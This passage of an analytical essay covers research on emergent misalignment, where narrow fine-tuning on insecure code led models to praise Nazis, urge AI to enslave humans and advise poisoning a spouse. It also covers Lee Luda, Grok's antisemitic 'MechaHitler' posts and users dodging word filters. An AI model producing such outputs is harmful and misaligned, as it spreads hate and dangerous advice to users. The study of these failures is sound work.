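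The fine-tuned models wrote insecure code, as trained, but they also praised the Nazis, proposed that AI should enslave humans and advised a user who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins with antifreeze. One called Hitler a "misunderstood genius" (Nolan, 2025, *Researchers trained AI models to write flawed code*). Fine-tuned GPT-4o gave such answers to 20 percent of a selected set of questions and 5.9 percent of a larger set, while the version without the extra training almost never did. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

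*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts their control experiments, in which training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The insecure code was much the same with or without that request, so the effect seems to have depended on what the code implied about its writer. Fine-tuning on numbers with ugly associations also had the effect. One was 1488, whose first half stands for the "fourteen words" that a user had dictated to Tay.

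Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI offered an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to find features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice or code. The feature with the strongest effect was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters. When the researchers strengthened it in the ordinary GPT-4o, the model gave malicious answers. When they suppressed it in the fine-tuned models, those models gave such answers less often.

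They suggest that a model learns many characters, or personas, from its original training data, and that some of these are more likely than others to write bad code. Strengthening a malicious persona can therefore make the model better at predicting bad code, but it also brings in that persona's opinions on many other subjects. Training on 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the change.

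Two papers from the summer of 2026 looked for the persona in models that had not yet been fine-tuned. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) gave one such model the same text twice, first after an instruction that the speaker was reckless and then after one that the speaker was careful. Nadaf used the difference in the model's internal activity to identify a set of directions. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding them to the model without fine-tuning raised the rate to as much as 45.4 percent.

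This evidence is weaker than it looks, because removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it is less surprising that nothing spread beyond that task. Nadaf also used only one model. In that model's free answers, the educational version of the code caused at least as much misalignment as the plain version, contrary to Betley's result.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what kind of text such features come from. They searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most strongly, and found stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and much sarcasm and mockery. They used web documents as a substitute because the developers of the four models have not published their training data, and a document may activate a feature without having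 helped create it.

Vetter and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the documents themselves, which did not reliably make the models misaligned. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that another model had written from the same documents did, producing misaligned answers at rates up to 10.8 percent. In a matched comparison on one of the models, Gemma 3, the rate was 10.4 percent with these pairs and 4 percent with pairs written from random documents. If a model simply returned what it was given, the villains' own words should have worked at least as well as the pairs. One interpretation in the paper is that fine-tuning attaches a character the model already has to the role of assistant, rather than teaching it a new one.

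Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) question the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They could predict which questions would get evil answers by measuring, before fine-tuning, how close each question was to the fine-tuning examples in the model's internal representation. Closer questions tended to get worse answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. Changing only the format of the examples, such as by turning medical advice into code, lowered the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average. Models that had only been told to be evil showed no such pattern with distance.

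This counts against the idea that the whole model switches to an evil character. It is less of a problem for Wang and colleagues' more modest claim that fine-tuning strengthens certain features, since the effect could vary from question to question. Both sides attribute much of the result to the model's earlier training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

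### Which input is the mirror reflecting?

The Nazi opinions in Betley's result were certainly not in the 6,000 coding examples. But GPT-4o had first learned from an enormous amount of text, which must have included propaganda, arguments about Hitler, and fiction with Nazis in it. Accounts of the result sometimes leave this out and make the opinions seem to have no source. The result is therefore consistent with the looser version of the mirror claim, that everything has a source somewhere.

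Faithful reflection of the original data doesn't explain why the share of malicious answers to the selected questions rose from almost none to a fifth after fine-tuning, since those data hadn't changed. The two figures can't both be the true proportion of malice in the data, and probably neither is. The first is due in large part to OpenAI's efforts to make the model behave, and the second to a small set of fine-tuning examples on a different subject.

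This makes it risky to infer a model's input from its output. If a model can praise Hitler after being trained on bad code, then a chatbot's praise of Hitler doesn't prove that its users taught it to, or that anyone who chose its latest training data was a Nazi. Tay was a much simpler program, and there is no reason to think that anything like emergent misalignment happened to it. But Tay's tweets were also unreliable evidence of what its users had taught it, except for the tweets they dictated, which matched their words exactly and probably involved no learning.

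## Later incidents with better-documented causes

Nobody outside Microsoft can trace most of Tay's tweets to their source. Three later incidents left better evidence. A regulator investigated the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda. The company behind Grok published some of the instructions it blamed for the bot's praise of Hitler. Anyone could repeat the searches for which Google returned advice to call the emergency services.

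### Lee Luda and the private messages

Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, launched the chatbot Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger in December 2020. The bot had the persona of a 20-year-old female student, and more than 750,000 people talked to it within about three weeks. Some of them posted screenshots of hateful replies about minorities. When asked about lesbians, for example, the bot replied that it really hated them and found them creepy. Scatter Lab withdrew it in January 2021.

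Luda was trained on private conversations from KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging service. Customers of Science of Love, another Scatter Lab app, had uploaded the conversations to find out how much a partner liked them. In April 2021 the Personal Information Protection Commission, the country's privacy regulator, found that the company had used about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 people without proper consent, and fined it about 103 million won (roughly $92,000). The commission also said that Luda picked its replies from a Scatter Lab database of about 100 million messages by women in their twenties.

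So Luda was a retrieval program that sent sentences real people had written, and the evidence for this is much better than what we have for Tay. Some users received what looked like strangers' names and addresses. Trolls hadn't put any of this into the database. During the controversy, Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, said the company was preparing to use abusive conversations to teach Luda better answers, which suggests that users' messages had not yet changed the bot.

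Whoever wrote "I really hate them" may have been talking about cockroaches, and Luda may have made the sentence offensive by using it to answer a question about lesbians. But 100 million private messages surely included some real contempt. If only one in 100,000 was hostile to a minority, the database contained 1,000 such messages. A question about that minority would tend to retrieve the messages that mentioned it, so an attitude that was very rare in the database could become a common answer.

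Luda's users did behave badly, trading tips on some Korean message boards for getting the bot to talk about sex despite the words Scatter Lab had blocked. Press coverage often combined this with the hateful replies, which were a separate problem. Luda insulted lesbians only after users raised the subject, and some users were no doubt hoping for a bad answer. Still, asking a chatbot what it thinks of lesbians is much less of an attack than dictating a slogan to it. Nobody has counted how many of the hateful replies followed leading questions. I suspect the replies were mostly due to the stored messages and the way Luda matched them to questions, and that users mainly influenced when they appeared.

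Scatter Lab apologised, said that Luda's remarks did not reflect the company's views, and compared the bot to a child who had just begun talking to people. The comparison is misleading because it suggests that Luda learned to make such remarks from its users, when its replies came from messages that Scatter Lab had selected before anyone used the bot.

### Grok and the three explanations

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People on X (formerly Twitter) can tag its account in a conversation to get a public reply. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, mocked Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game Wolfenstein 3D.

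Musk had been promising for weeks to overhaul Grok, which he accused of "parroting legacy media". According to Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025), he asked X's users in June for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use as training data. The replies included a claim that Covid vaccines had killed millions of people, though they may never have been used to train the version of Grok that produced the offensive posts. Then, over the weekend of 4 July, xAI changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before any user writes to it. xAI now instructed Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames "user prompts" for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts*, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated".

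The best-known exchange began when a troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg called children who had died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists". (A real woman of that name had to explain that the account wasn't hers.) Grok wrote that people with surnames like Steinberg kept turning up in anti-white activism, and added "every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme. A user asked which twentieth-century historical figure would be best suited to deal with the problem. "Adolf Hitler, no question," Grok replied. When somebody asked why, it described rounding people up and sending them to camps.

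The next day Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. This is close to the misuse view, although Musk also admitted a weakness in the product. His explanation fits the question about a historical figure, which was plainly meant to elicit Hitler's name, but it fits the remark about surnames badly. Czopek reports that the troll's post was about dead children, not Jews, so Grok made that connection itself. The Decoder and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) also report that some antisemitic comments appeared without clear prompting.

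xAI gave a different explanation late on 11 July. It said that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a change to the code around Grok had brought back a set of outdated instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. (By coincidence, Tay lasted about as long.) Staff ran what engineers call ablations, in which they take out one part of a system at a time to see whether the fault goes away. They blamed three instructions, which Engadget reproduces:

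- Grok should tell it like it is and not be "afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand a post's tone, context and language, and reflect them in its response.
- It should reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to follow earlier posts in a thread, hateful ones included, when it should have refused.

This would account for some of the replies that looked unprompted. Many people can post in one thread on X, so a user could tag Grok with an innocent question under a neo-Nazi's post, and Grok would match the neo-Nazi's tone. The hateful input would then come from another user. It is unknown how many of the replies had nothing hateful above them, and neither Musk's first explanation nor xAI's account of the thread easily explains those replies.

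The published system prompt doesn't settle the matter. xAI had promised in May to put Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could check them. The line about politically incorrect claims was in the public version, and The Verge reported that xAI deleted it on the evening of 8 July. But xAI blamed the outdated instructions in its statement and did not list that line as a cause. xAI may have ruled it out through the tests, but it released no results. And if the outdated instructions entered through other code, as xAI said, the public prompt did not include everything Grok had been told that day.

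None of the instructions mentions Jews or Hitler, so that content had to come from somewhere else. xAI's apology, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model". That may be true of what changed on 7 July. But if removing the three lines stops the antisemitic posts, this shows only that the lines were necessary with this model, and a different model with the same instructions might only have been rude.

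Musk himself undercut the claim within days. He complained that he had spent hours trying to correct Grok through its system prompt, and that too much "garbage" was coming in through the underlying model's training data. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Czopek that Grok had learned partly from posts on X and that a single sentence in the instructions can fundamentally change how such a system responds. Taken together, these remarks suggest that the most plausible account is that the training data made the antisemitic replies possible and the instructions made them likely. In emergent misalignment, a small change also brought out something a model had learned earlier, but that change was extra training.

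Grok's own explanations deserve no weight as evidence here, although people shared such posts as confessions. During the episode it posted that "Elon's recent tweaks just dialed down the woke filters", and afterwards that outdated code had made it an "unwitting echo" of extremists. A language model can't look up what its developers did to it unless somebody gives it that information, and Grok could have drawn both explanations from what people on X were already saying.

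xAI's choices affected how Grok responded to users, as well as its code and data. The company trained Grok to be as compliant as it was, wrote its instructions and selected its training data. It had also had a warning in May, when Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and taxes. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. Lawmakers asked in the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) what checks the company had actually introduced, and whether its tests before the July update had shown any sign of trouble. If xAI's account is correct, either the new review missed the old instructions or the change bypassed it.

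### Google's AI Overviews and the search for "alone"

AI Overviews are summaries that a language model writes at the top of Google's search results, drawing on web pages that the search retrieves. In August 2026 a Reddit user noticed that they gave very different answers to people who said they were alone with members of different groups. Tangermann and Christian (2026) confirmed this in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone*. When they searched for "I'm alone with an African", the answer began with advice to lock the door, move somewhere safe and call the emergency services "if you are in immediate danger or feel unsafe". It did say that being alone with another person is only a concern if you feel threatened, but then it repeated the advice to call for help or leave.

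Other people tried similar queries about other groups. Bhaskar Mitra, who studies information retrieval, the science behind search engines, got a similar response about Muslims and described it three days later (Mitra, 2026, *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query*). Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim* collected screenshots from social media, and *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (Drecksler, 2026) summarised further tests by Futurism, Tangermann and Christian's magazine.

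| Group named in the search | What the AI Overview advised | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| African, Indian | Call the emergency services or leave the area | Tangermann and Christian |
| Pakistani | A similar warning | Drecksler |
| Brit | Offer tea and remark on the weather | Drecksler |
| Muslim | Leave or call 911 if you feel unsafe; treat the person with "standard human respect" | Islam Channel |
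| Israeli | An Israeli is "an individual, just like anyone else" | Islam Channel |
| Christian, Hindu | No comparable warning | Mitra |

The method is good because if two searches differ only in the group they name, and the answers differ consistently, the group's name must have made the difference. Hofmann and colleagues' experiment with dialects relied on the same logic. But "Brit" is a jokey word that can prompt a jokey answer, so "a British person" and "an Indian person" would make a fairer pair. The tester also has to repeat each search, because the same words don't always produce the same answer.

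Mitra gives two reasons for that. Search results commonly depend on who is searching, where, and when. Google may also be sampling from the model's possible responses, which would add randomness even when the same person searches from the same place. Mitra notes that other people had reported similar warnings for other religions and identities.

Chance alone can produce screenshots that appear to show racism. Suppose that Google showed the warning in 30 percent of these searches, whatever the group. Of the people who ran one search for "African" and one for "Brit", 21 percent (0.3 × 0.7) would get a warning only for "African", and another 21 percent would get one only for "Brit". If only the first set posted their screenshots, people would see a racist pattern that wasn't there. With 100 searches for each group, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 13 percentage points, so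 a few hundred searches could have settled the question.

Nobody seems to have published a test of that size before Google changed the answers. I still doubt that chance explains the whole pattern, because Futurism got warnings for people from numerous countries but harmless answers for the Western nationalities it tried, and users on social media described much the same division. But there is some evidence the other way. In a forum thread started by Abyssian, *And because I had to try it…*, another user tried similar sentences on Gemini, Google's chatbot, in separate private sessions. "I'm alone with a big white guy" got the emergency advice, while "a black man" and "a white man" both got a mild question about what was going on. One anonymous user's test of a different Google product can't rule out bias in AI Overviews, but it does show why a screenshot about a "big black guy" should be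 compared with one about a "big white guy".

### Was it a call for help?

The warnings make more sense if the system treated the search as a message from a frightened person. "I'm alone with an African" is an odd search because it doesn't ask for information, and a person who typed it might well be scared, with or without good reason. According to Drecksler, Google told Futurism that the word "alone" had triggered a safety flag.

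There is independent evidence that AI Overviews were responding to searches that summer as if to personal messages. *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal* (Mehta, 2026) reported in June that a search for "you mean a lot to me" had produced an apparently flirtatious reply. A month earlier, words like "ignore" and "remember" had made the feature malfunction. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, later explained how a single searched word had broken it (MediaPost, *A Word That 'Broke' Google AI Overviews*, 2026).

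The call-for-help reading is probably right about why the warnings appeared at all. It is also a fair defence of their tone, since a system should mention the emergency services when a user may be in real danger. But it can't explain why the response about a Brit mentioned tea instead. All these searches included the word "alone", so a flag that responded only to that word would have sent people with a Brit to the police as well. If an emergency operator sent a car when a caller was alone with an Indian but joked when a caller was alone with an Englishman, wanting to help wouldn't excuse treating only the Indian as a danger.

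Google acknowledged in a post on X, quoted by Islam Channel, that its answers to such searches "aren't what they should be". The company added that results varied a lot from search to search and that the inconsistent warnings weren't "unique to any one group". That last point is true, but it doesn't rule out bias, which can affect more than one group.

Searches that named nationalities became neutral after Futurism contacted Google, but Drecksler reports that a search about someone from Virginia Beach, Virginia, still brought up the warning. Since people from Virginia Beach are not a well-known target of prejudice, the warning may have been close to the default for anyone "from" somewhere. Nationalities like "Brit" may have avoided it because the model produced plenty of pleasant descriptions of them. In that case, the bias lay more in exempting a few favoured groups than in singling out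 Africans as dangerous. Google also appears to have corrected the answers that made the news without correcting whatever triggered the warning.

The training data, the retrieved web pages and the safety flag could each have contributed to the difference between groups, and Google has not said how much each did. A month earlier, it had blamed web pages in a similar case. Users had compared answers to "is it ok to only want a white doctor?" and the same question about a Black doctor, and Katie Miller, a conservative podcaster, complained that the result was "peak woke". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026) reports that Google replied that the response seemed to be "picking up particular web pages". Outsiders can hardly check such explanations. In The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), a researcher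 said that typing searches into the ordinary page was "unfortunately, the only option we have", because products like this don't typically offer researchers more controlled access.

### Taking the hostile users away

One way to divide the blame is to ask how much of an incident would still have happened if every user had meant well. In Google's case, almost all of it would have. The searches contained no slurs, tricks or dictated text, and the people who typed them might have been nervous, curious or bored. The misuse view doesn't fit because there was no user to blame. The design view, which holds a maker responsible for what its product can be led to say, fits much better, even though these users weren't leading the product to say anything. Google also had less excuse than Microsoft for not foreseeing the problem, because swapping the name of a group is a standard test that a tester could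 have run in an afternoon.

The misuse view explains only part of the Grok incident. The exchange about Hitler would probably not have happened without the troll and the leading question, but some of the unprompted replies would presumably have appeared anyway. xAI also said that Grok had deviated from its intended behaviour and blamed the company's own instructions, which contradicts the misuse view's claim that the system was working as intended. Microsoft never conceded as much about Tay.

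Lee Luda poses a different problem for the misuse view. One of that view's premises is that whoever supplies a message's content is its author. The content of Luda's replies came from women who had written privately to their partners and had no idea that a chatbot would send their words to strangers. If the premise were true, one of these women would be the author of Luda's remark about lesbians, even if she had been complaining about cockroaches, which is absurd. The premise works for "repeat after me" because the troll chose both the words and where they would appear. With Luda, Scatter Lab chose where the words would appear, and its program matched them to users' messages.

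Luda also suggests that good chatbot design takes more than keeping trolls out. The bot insulted minorities even though Scatter Lab had expected harassment and blocked some words. The bot's data came from ordinary people's conversations with loved ones, which sounds like a much safer source than Twitter.

German courts have begun to reject the idea that a machine only passes content on. In June 2026 a court in Munich held that AI Overviews are Google's own words and that the company is liable for false claims in them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*). *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) reports that two German courts had taken this position by October. The rulings concern falsehoods, so they wouldn't necessarily cover bad advice about being alone with an Indian. But Forrester's explanation of how such falsehoods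 arise applies more widely. A system can mix up two people or companies and combine true facts about each into a false statement about one of them. If every source was accurate, the error came from the system that combined them.

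## What the press said about Tay and whom it blamed

Some critics of the press coverage of Tay object that reporters called a program a racist, as if it had opinions. New America made this complaint about headlines that used "neo-Nazi" and "anti-Semite". Other critics object that reporters blamed Twitter's users instead of Microsoft. Scherer wrote within days of the launch that the media had "overwhelmingly focused" on the people who talked to Tay. Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé later tried to support this second complaint with figures in *Tay is you* (2019).

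The complaints are compatible, because the press could call Tay racist and also blame someone else for making it racist. Reporters sometimes did both in one sentence.

### Eight headlines

The first complaint best fits headlines in which only the bot acts. Sisley's (2016) headline for the magazine Dazed, *Microsoft's teen AI chatbot is now a really horrible racist*, uses "racist" as a noun, which ordinarily names a kind of person. Its only verb is "is", so it leaves out how the bot became racist. In The Forward's *Microsoft's A.I. Twitter Robot Praises Hitler, Endorses Trump, Denies Holocaust*, the bot is the subject of three active verbs, much as a politician would be.

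Other outlets' headlines mentioned someone besides Tay. The Telegraph's headline, in the table below, comes from the AI Incident Database's list of reports on Tay.

| Outlet | Headline | Who acts | What the insult describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Verge | "Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole" | Twitter | The bot |
| The Washington Post | "Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac" | Trolls | The bot |
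| Wired | "It's Your Fault Microsoft's Teen AI Turned Into Such a Jerk" | The bot changes, but "you" are at fault | The bot |
| The Telegraph | "Microsoft deletes 'teen girl' AI after it became a Hitler-loving sex robot" | Microsoft, after the bot has changed | The bot |
| Business Insider | "Microsoft is deleting its AI chatbot's incredibly racist tweets" | Microsoft | The tweets |
| MIT Technology Review | "Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot" | Microsoft | The bot |

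(The Verge and The Telegraph also squeezed in that the change had taken no more than a day.)

All eight headlines named Microsoft, but only MIT Technology Review presented the company as the source of the trouble, and it described Microsoft's role as accidental. The Telegraph and Business Insider showed Microsoft cleaning up. The Verge, the Post and Wired all blamed users, though not the same ones. The Post blamed "trolls", a hostile few, while Wired's "you" included readers who had never written to Tay.

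The word "racist" appears in only three of the eight, and Business Insider accurately applied it to the tweets. Several of the others contain worse terms, such as "genocidal maniac" and "neo-Nazi sexbot", which are obviously comic exaggerations but make Tay sound even more like a person.

The AI Incident Database lists 28 titles about Tay, which give a better sense of what was typical than eight headlines picked by hand. A few aren't journalism, such as Microsoft's apology. Eleven of the 28 titles contain "racist". Of the seven published by 27 March, four apply the word to Tay's tweets, statements or rants and three to the bot. All four later titles, from coverage of Tay's brief return on 30 March to IEEE Spectrum's 2019 history, apply it to the bot. "Racist chatbot" seems to have become the standard shorthand once the story was well known.

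Five of the 28 titles say that users corrupted Tay, while only Sinders's plainly blames the design. The numbers are small, and the list isn't a fair sample because members of the public submit articles and editors approve them. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) warns that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics.

The Verge's headline shows that both complaints can be right at once. "Taught" makes Twitter the cause, and "racist asshole" describes the bot. Similarly, people who say that parents taught a child to be racist blame the parents without denying that the child is racist. The first complaint applies to MIT Technology Review's headline, which calls the bot a neo-Nazi, but the second does not, because the headline presents Microsoft as having unleashed it. Neither complaint applies to Business Insider's headline, though the same is not true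 of its article.

### Below the headlines

Business Insider's *Microsoft deletes racist, genocidal tweets from AI chatbot Tay* (2016), another version of the same article, said Tay's racism was "not a product of Microsoft or of Tay itself". It blamed "racist humans on Twitter" who had noticed that Tay didn't understand what it was talking about. The outlet most careful with the word "racist" was also the most explicit in clearing the company. Further down, though, the article said Microsoft's developers had clearly not included any filters on Tay's vocabulary, and that the company was heavily criticized for this. The two passages are hard to reconcile, because if Microsoft left out filters that would have stopped the tweets, the tweets were partly its product.

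The Verge's article also blames both Twitter users and Microsoft. It opens by saying that Twitter corrupted "an innocent AI chatbot" and calls Tay a "robot parrot", but later complains that big corporations like Microsoft forget to take "any preventative measures" against prejudice. After telling readers it was their fault, Wired wrote that Microsoft had "an awful lot of egg on its face". It also pointed out that no human had the final decision on what Tay posted, unlike with M, an assistant Facebook had released the year before.

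Sisley's article is the best single example for both complaints. The headline calls the bot a racist, but in the text Sisley calls it an "innocent robot" whose remarks might only reflect how people had been talking to it. Sisley never faults Microsoft and is thankful that it deleted most of the tweets so quickly.

Other writers criticized Microsoft directly. Derek Mead of Motherboard, whom Ftrain quotes, asked who was in control of Tay and accused Microsoft of "a fundamental misunderstanding" of how much Twitter users like to troll. MIT Technology Review wrote that Tay's behaviour should not have surprised anyone at Microsoft. WGBH's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016) said that trolling had corrupted Tay, but also called the incident a warning to companies "overzealous" about sharing their AI with the public. Fortune wrote of Microsoft's "mistakes"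 and of a "well-intentioned AI experiment" in consecutive paragraphs.

The press therefore did put some blame on Microsoft. Even Scherer granted that most of the stories he had collected said or implied that the company should have seen this coming. But reporters mostly ranked the blame, putting what users had done in the headline and Microsoft's failure to prevent it further down. That order is defensible for tweets that users dictated, but for the others it was a guess, because reporters didn't know where the words had come from.

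The press also had poor evidence. The blog Exploring Possibility Space noted that Business Insider appeared to have used pictures trolls had posted on social media rather than the original Twitter threads, where any "repeat after me" would have been visible. It also described the New York Times's article as a digest of reporting by The Guardian and Business Insider. If that is fair, agreement between the outlets is weaker evidence than it would be if each had investigated for itself.

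### A study of 56 stories

In media research, a news story's frame is the choice of what to include and emphasize, which suggests to readers what the problem is and who caused it. Reporters can frame the same event as a fight, a personal tragedy or a scandal without getting any facts wrong.

Suárez-Gonzalo and her colleagues at Pompeu Fabra University in Spain collected 56 stories about Tay from 13 news sites. They began with the digital newspapers most read in Spain and kept those with at least two stories entirely about Tay. Then they added international dailies and technology sites, including The Guardian, The Verge and Wired. Three coders sorted the stories using five frames from Semetko and Valkenburg's 2000 study of news about European politics: conflict, human interest, economic consequences, morality and attribution of responsibility.

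The coders agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. About half of the stories mainly used the responsibility frame, and 8 of the 56 also used the conflict frame. None used the economic or moral frames, which is a little surprising because the story involved Nazi slogans and one of the world's biggest companies.

The coders also recorded whom each story held responsible, what it gave as the cause and the consequence, and who it suggested had suffered:

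| Question | Answer in the story | Share of stories |
|---|---|---|
| Who was responsible? | Twitter users | 40% |
| | Microsoft | 17% |
| What caused it? | An orchestrated attack | A third |
| | Interaction between people and Tay's software | 18% |
| | A failure of the machine-learning code | 14% |
| What was the consequence? | Microsoft disconnected Tay and apologised | A third |
| | Tay became a mirror of the worst of humanity | 25% |
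| Who was harmed? | Tay, as a human being or "baby robot" | 33% |
| | The groups Tay had insulted, including women | 12% |
| | AI in general | 9% |
| | Twitter users, or humans in general | 9% |
| | Microsoft | 5% |

The most damning finding is that stories presenting Tay as the victim outnumbered those presenting the people it had insulted as victims by nearly three to one. Even if trolls had dictated every word, a slur hurts the person it is about, not the program that posted it. The first complaint also applies better to this sympathy for Tay than to the word "racist", because feeling sorry for Tay means crediting it with feelings.

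The study's sample is small, at 56 stories, and comes from outlets chosen for their importance to readers in Spain, so the results may not describe the American press, which broke much of the story. The study doesn't break the results down by outlet or language. The figure of 0.91 covers only the five frames, and the study gives no separate figure for the coding of blame, which is probably harder to agree on. The Verge blamed Twitter at the top of its article and Microsoft near the end, and a story like that could go in either row.

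Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. It gives the count as six Spanish sites and seven English ones, but lists seven Spanish and six English. No whole number of stories out of 56 rounds to 40, 17 or 33 percent, so some of the percentages must be approximate or calculated from a different total. Forty percent is 22 or 23 stories and 17 percent is 9 or 10, so the gap between users and Microsoft would have closed if coders had moved six or seven stories from one row to the other.

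A bigger problem is that the paper says its sample runs from April to November 2016, but Tay was launched, withdrawn and briefly revived in March. If those dates are right, the study left out all the coverage from the first week, including every headline discussed above, and measured only how the press later remembered Tay. The dates may be a mistake, since the paper also says Tay launched on a Saturday, when it was a Wednesday.

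### Did the press repeat Microsoft's account?

Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues conclude that the media adopted Microsoft's version of events, in which malicious users attacked a vulnerable bot. They say this coverage helped build a friendly image of AI that nobody had to answer for. They argue that everyone who interacted with Tay shared responsibility for what it did, but that only the people who designed and released it should have to account for it.

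Some of their figures support the conclusion. Stories blamed users more than twice as often as Microsoft. Twenty-one percent of the stories repeated remarks about the future of AI that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made at the company's annual conference, which opened a week after Tay's launch. The remark they repeated most often was that Microsoft wanted to build technology that "gets the best of humanity and not the worst", a line that promotes the company even when it ends a story about Holocaust denial.

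The paper's discussion section says that most of the stories explained the event as an orchestrated attack, the explanation in Peter Lee's apology, but in its results only a third did. Another 32 percent gave a different cause, either the interaction between people and software or a failure in the code, and the remaining third or so apparently gave none. The stories that held users responsible were the largest group, at 40 percent, but not a majority.

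The Verge and Business Insider seem to have blamed users after looking at the tweets, rather than by copying Microsoft. The Verge had published its article by 6:50 on the morning of 24 March and added Microsoft's first statement about four hours later. Business Insider's Indian edition carries an early version of that outlet's article, which already clears Microsoft of Tay's racism even though the company "did not immediately respond to a request for comment". Lee didn't publish his apology until 25 March.

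But Microsoft had already influenced the press through its advertising, which said that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". The Verge paraphrased this in its opening paragraph, and Sisley quoted it to explain why Tay's remarks reflected its users. They were repeating Microsoft's sales pitch as much as its excuse. A reporter who believed that line would naturally conclude that Twitter had taught Tay to be racist, even though nobody has shown that Tay reused what people told it.

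The press's borrowing from Microsoft became easier to see after Lee apologised. The BBC reported that Microsoft had made clear that Tay's views were "a result of nurture, not nature", and compared corrupting the "well-meaning Tay" to teaching a Furby, a talking toy, to swear. But in the same article, it quoted Lee's acceptance of "full responsibility" and noted that he hadn't explained the vulnerability. It also opened by saying that Microsoft had apologised for *creating* a chatbot that turned into a "holocaust-denying racist", wording that a publicist would be unlikely to choose.

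### Other studies, and the coverage of Grok

No other content analysis of the Tay stories seems to exist, and nobody seems to have compared them systematically with the coverage of Grok. The closest studies are broader. Oyarzun Peralta (2019), in *'Algorithmic Bias' through the Media Lens*, examined 187 articles about algorithmic bias in mainstream British newspapers and technology publications for signs that they reproduced the corporate view. The main finding was that the framing did not change abruptly after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Brantner and Saurwein, in *Covering Technology Risks and Responsibility*, studied news about automation, algorithms, robots and AI together, which is too broad to support conclusions about one chatbot.

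Richards and colleagues used the AI Incident Database to study what happens after AI incidents are reported. They analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 reports and found that having an identifiable culprit did not bring more accountability. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and run the system drew few or no formal responses. Demand for action was greatest after incidents in which the system's maker was unknown, mostly deepfakes. So the press did not necessarily put much pressure on Microsoft by naming it in every headline about Tay. Microsoft did apologise within two days, which makes Tay unusual in this database.

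When Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, several journalists contrasted it with Tay. In *Grok's Nazi turn is the latest in a long line*, an analysis for The Independent, Hall wrote that users had tricked Tay, whereas Grok "appears to have been directed by Musk to be more open to racism". Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) likewise reported that Twitter users had "baited" Tay, but that changes to Grok seemed to have encouraged its toxic posts. Ringer, a researcher, said in The Spokesman-Review that in a reasonable world Musk would have to take responsibility and explain what had happened.

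Reporters were probably right to treat the two cases differently. xAI had published an instruction about politically incorrect claims days before Grok's posts, and Musk had announced the changes himself, while Microsoft disclosed almost nothing about how Tay worked. Musk is also far more famous than Peter Lee, so reporters could more easily make him the subject of a sentence. But by 2025 the coverage no longer mentioned the doubts about Tay. Both outlets presented the trickery as the whole explanation and did not mention Microsoft's design or the tweets that nobody had asked for.

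The Spokesman-Review also interviewed people Grok had harmed. Ringer told the paper about refusing to spend research money on a model that had been "spreading genocidal rhetoric about my ethnic group". Will Stancil, an activist, was considering legal action over Grok's posts about him. By contrast, only 12 percent of the stories about Tay had identified the insulted groups as the injured party, though two people in one article don't establish a trend.

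After Tay, the press kept writing headlines that present the bot as the actor. The OECD's *Grok AI Spreads Politically Biased and Antisemitic Content After 'Improvements'* (2025), a page in its catalogue of AI incidents, lists the headline "Why did Grok call for another Holocaust?" from the newspaper Israel Hayom.

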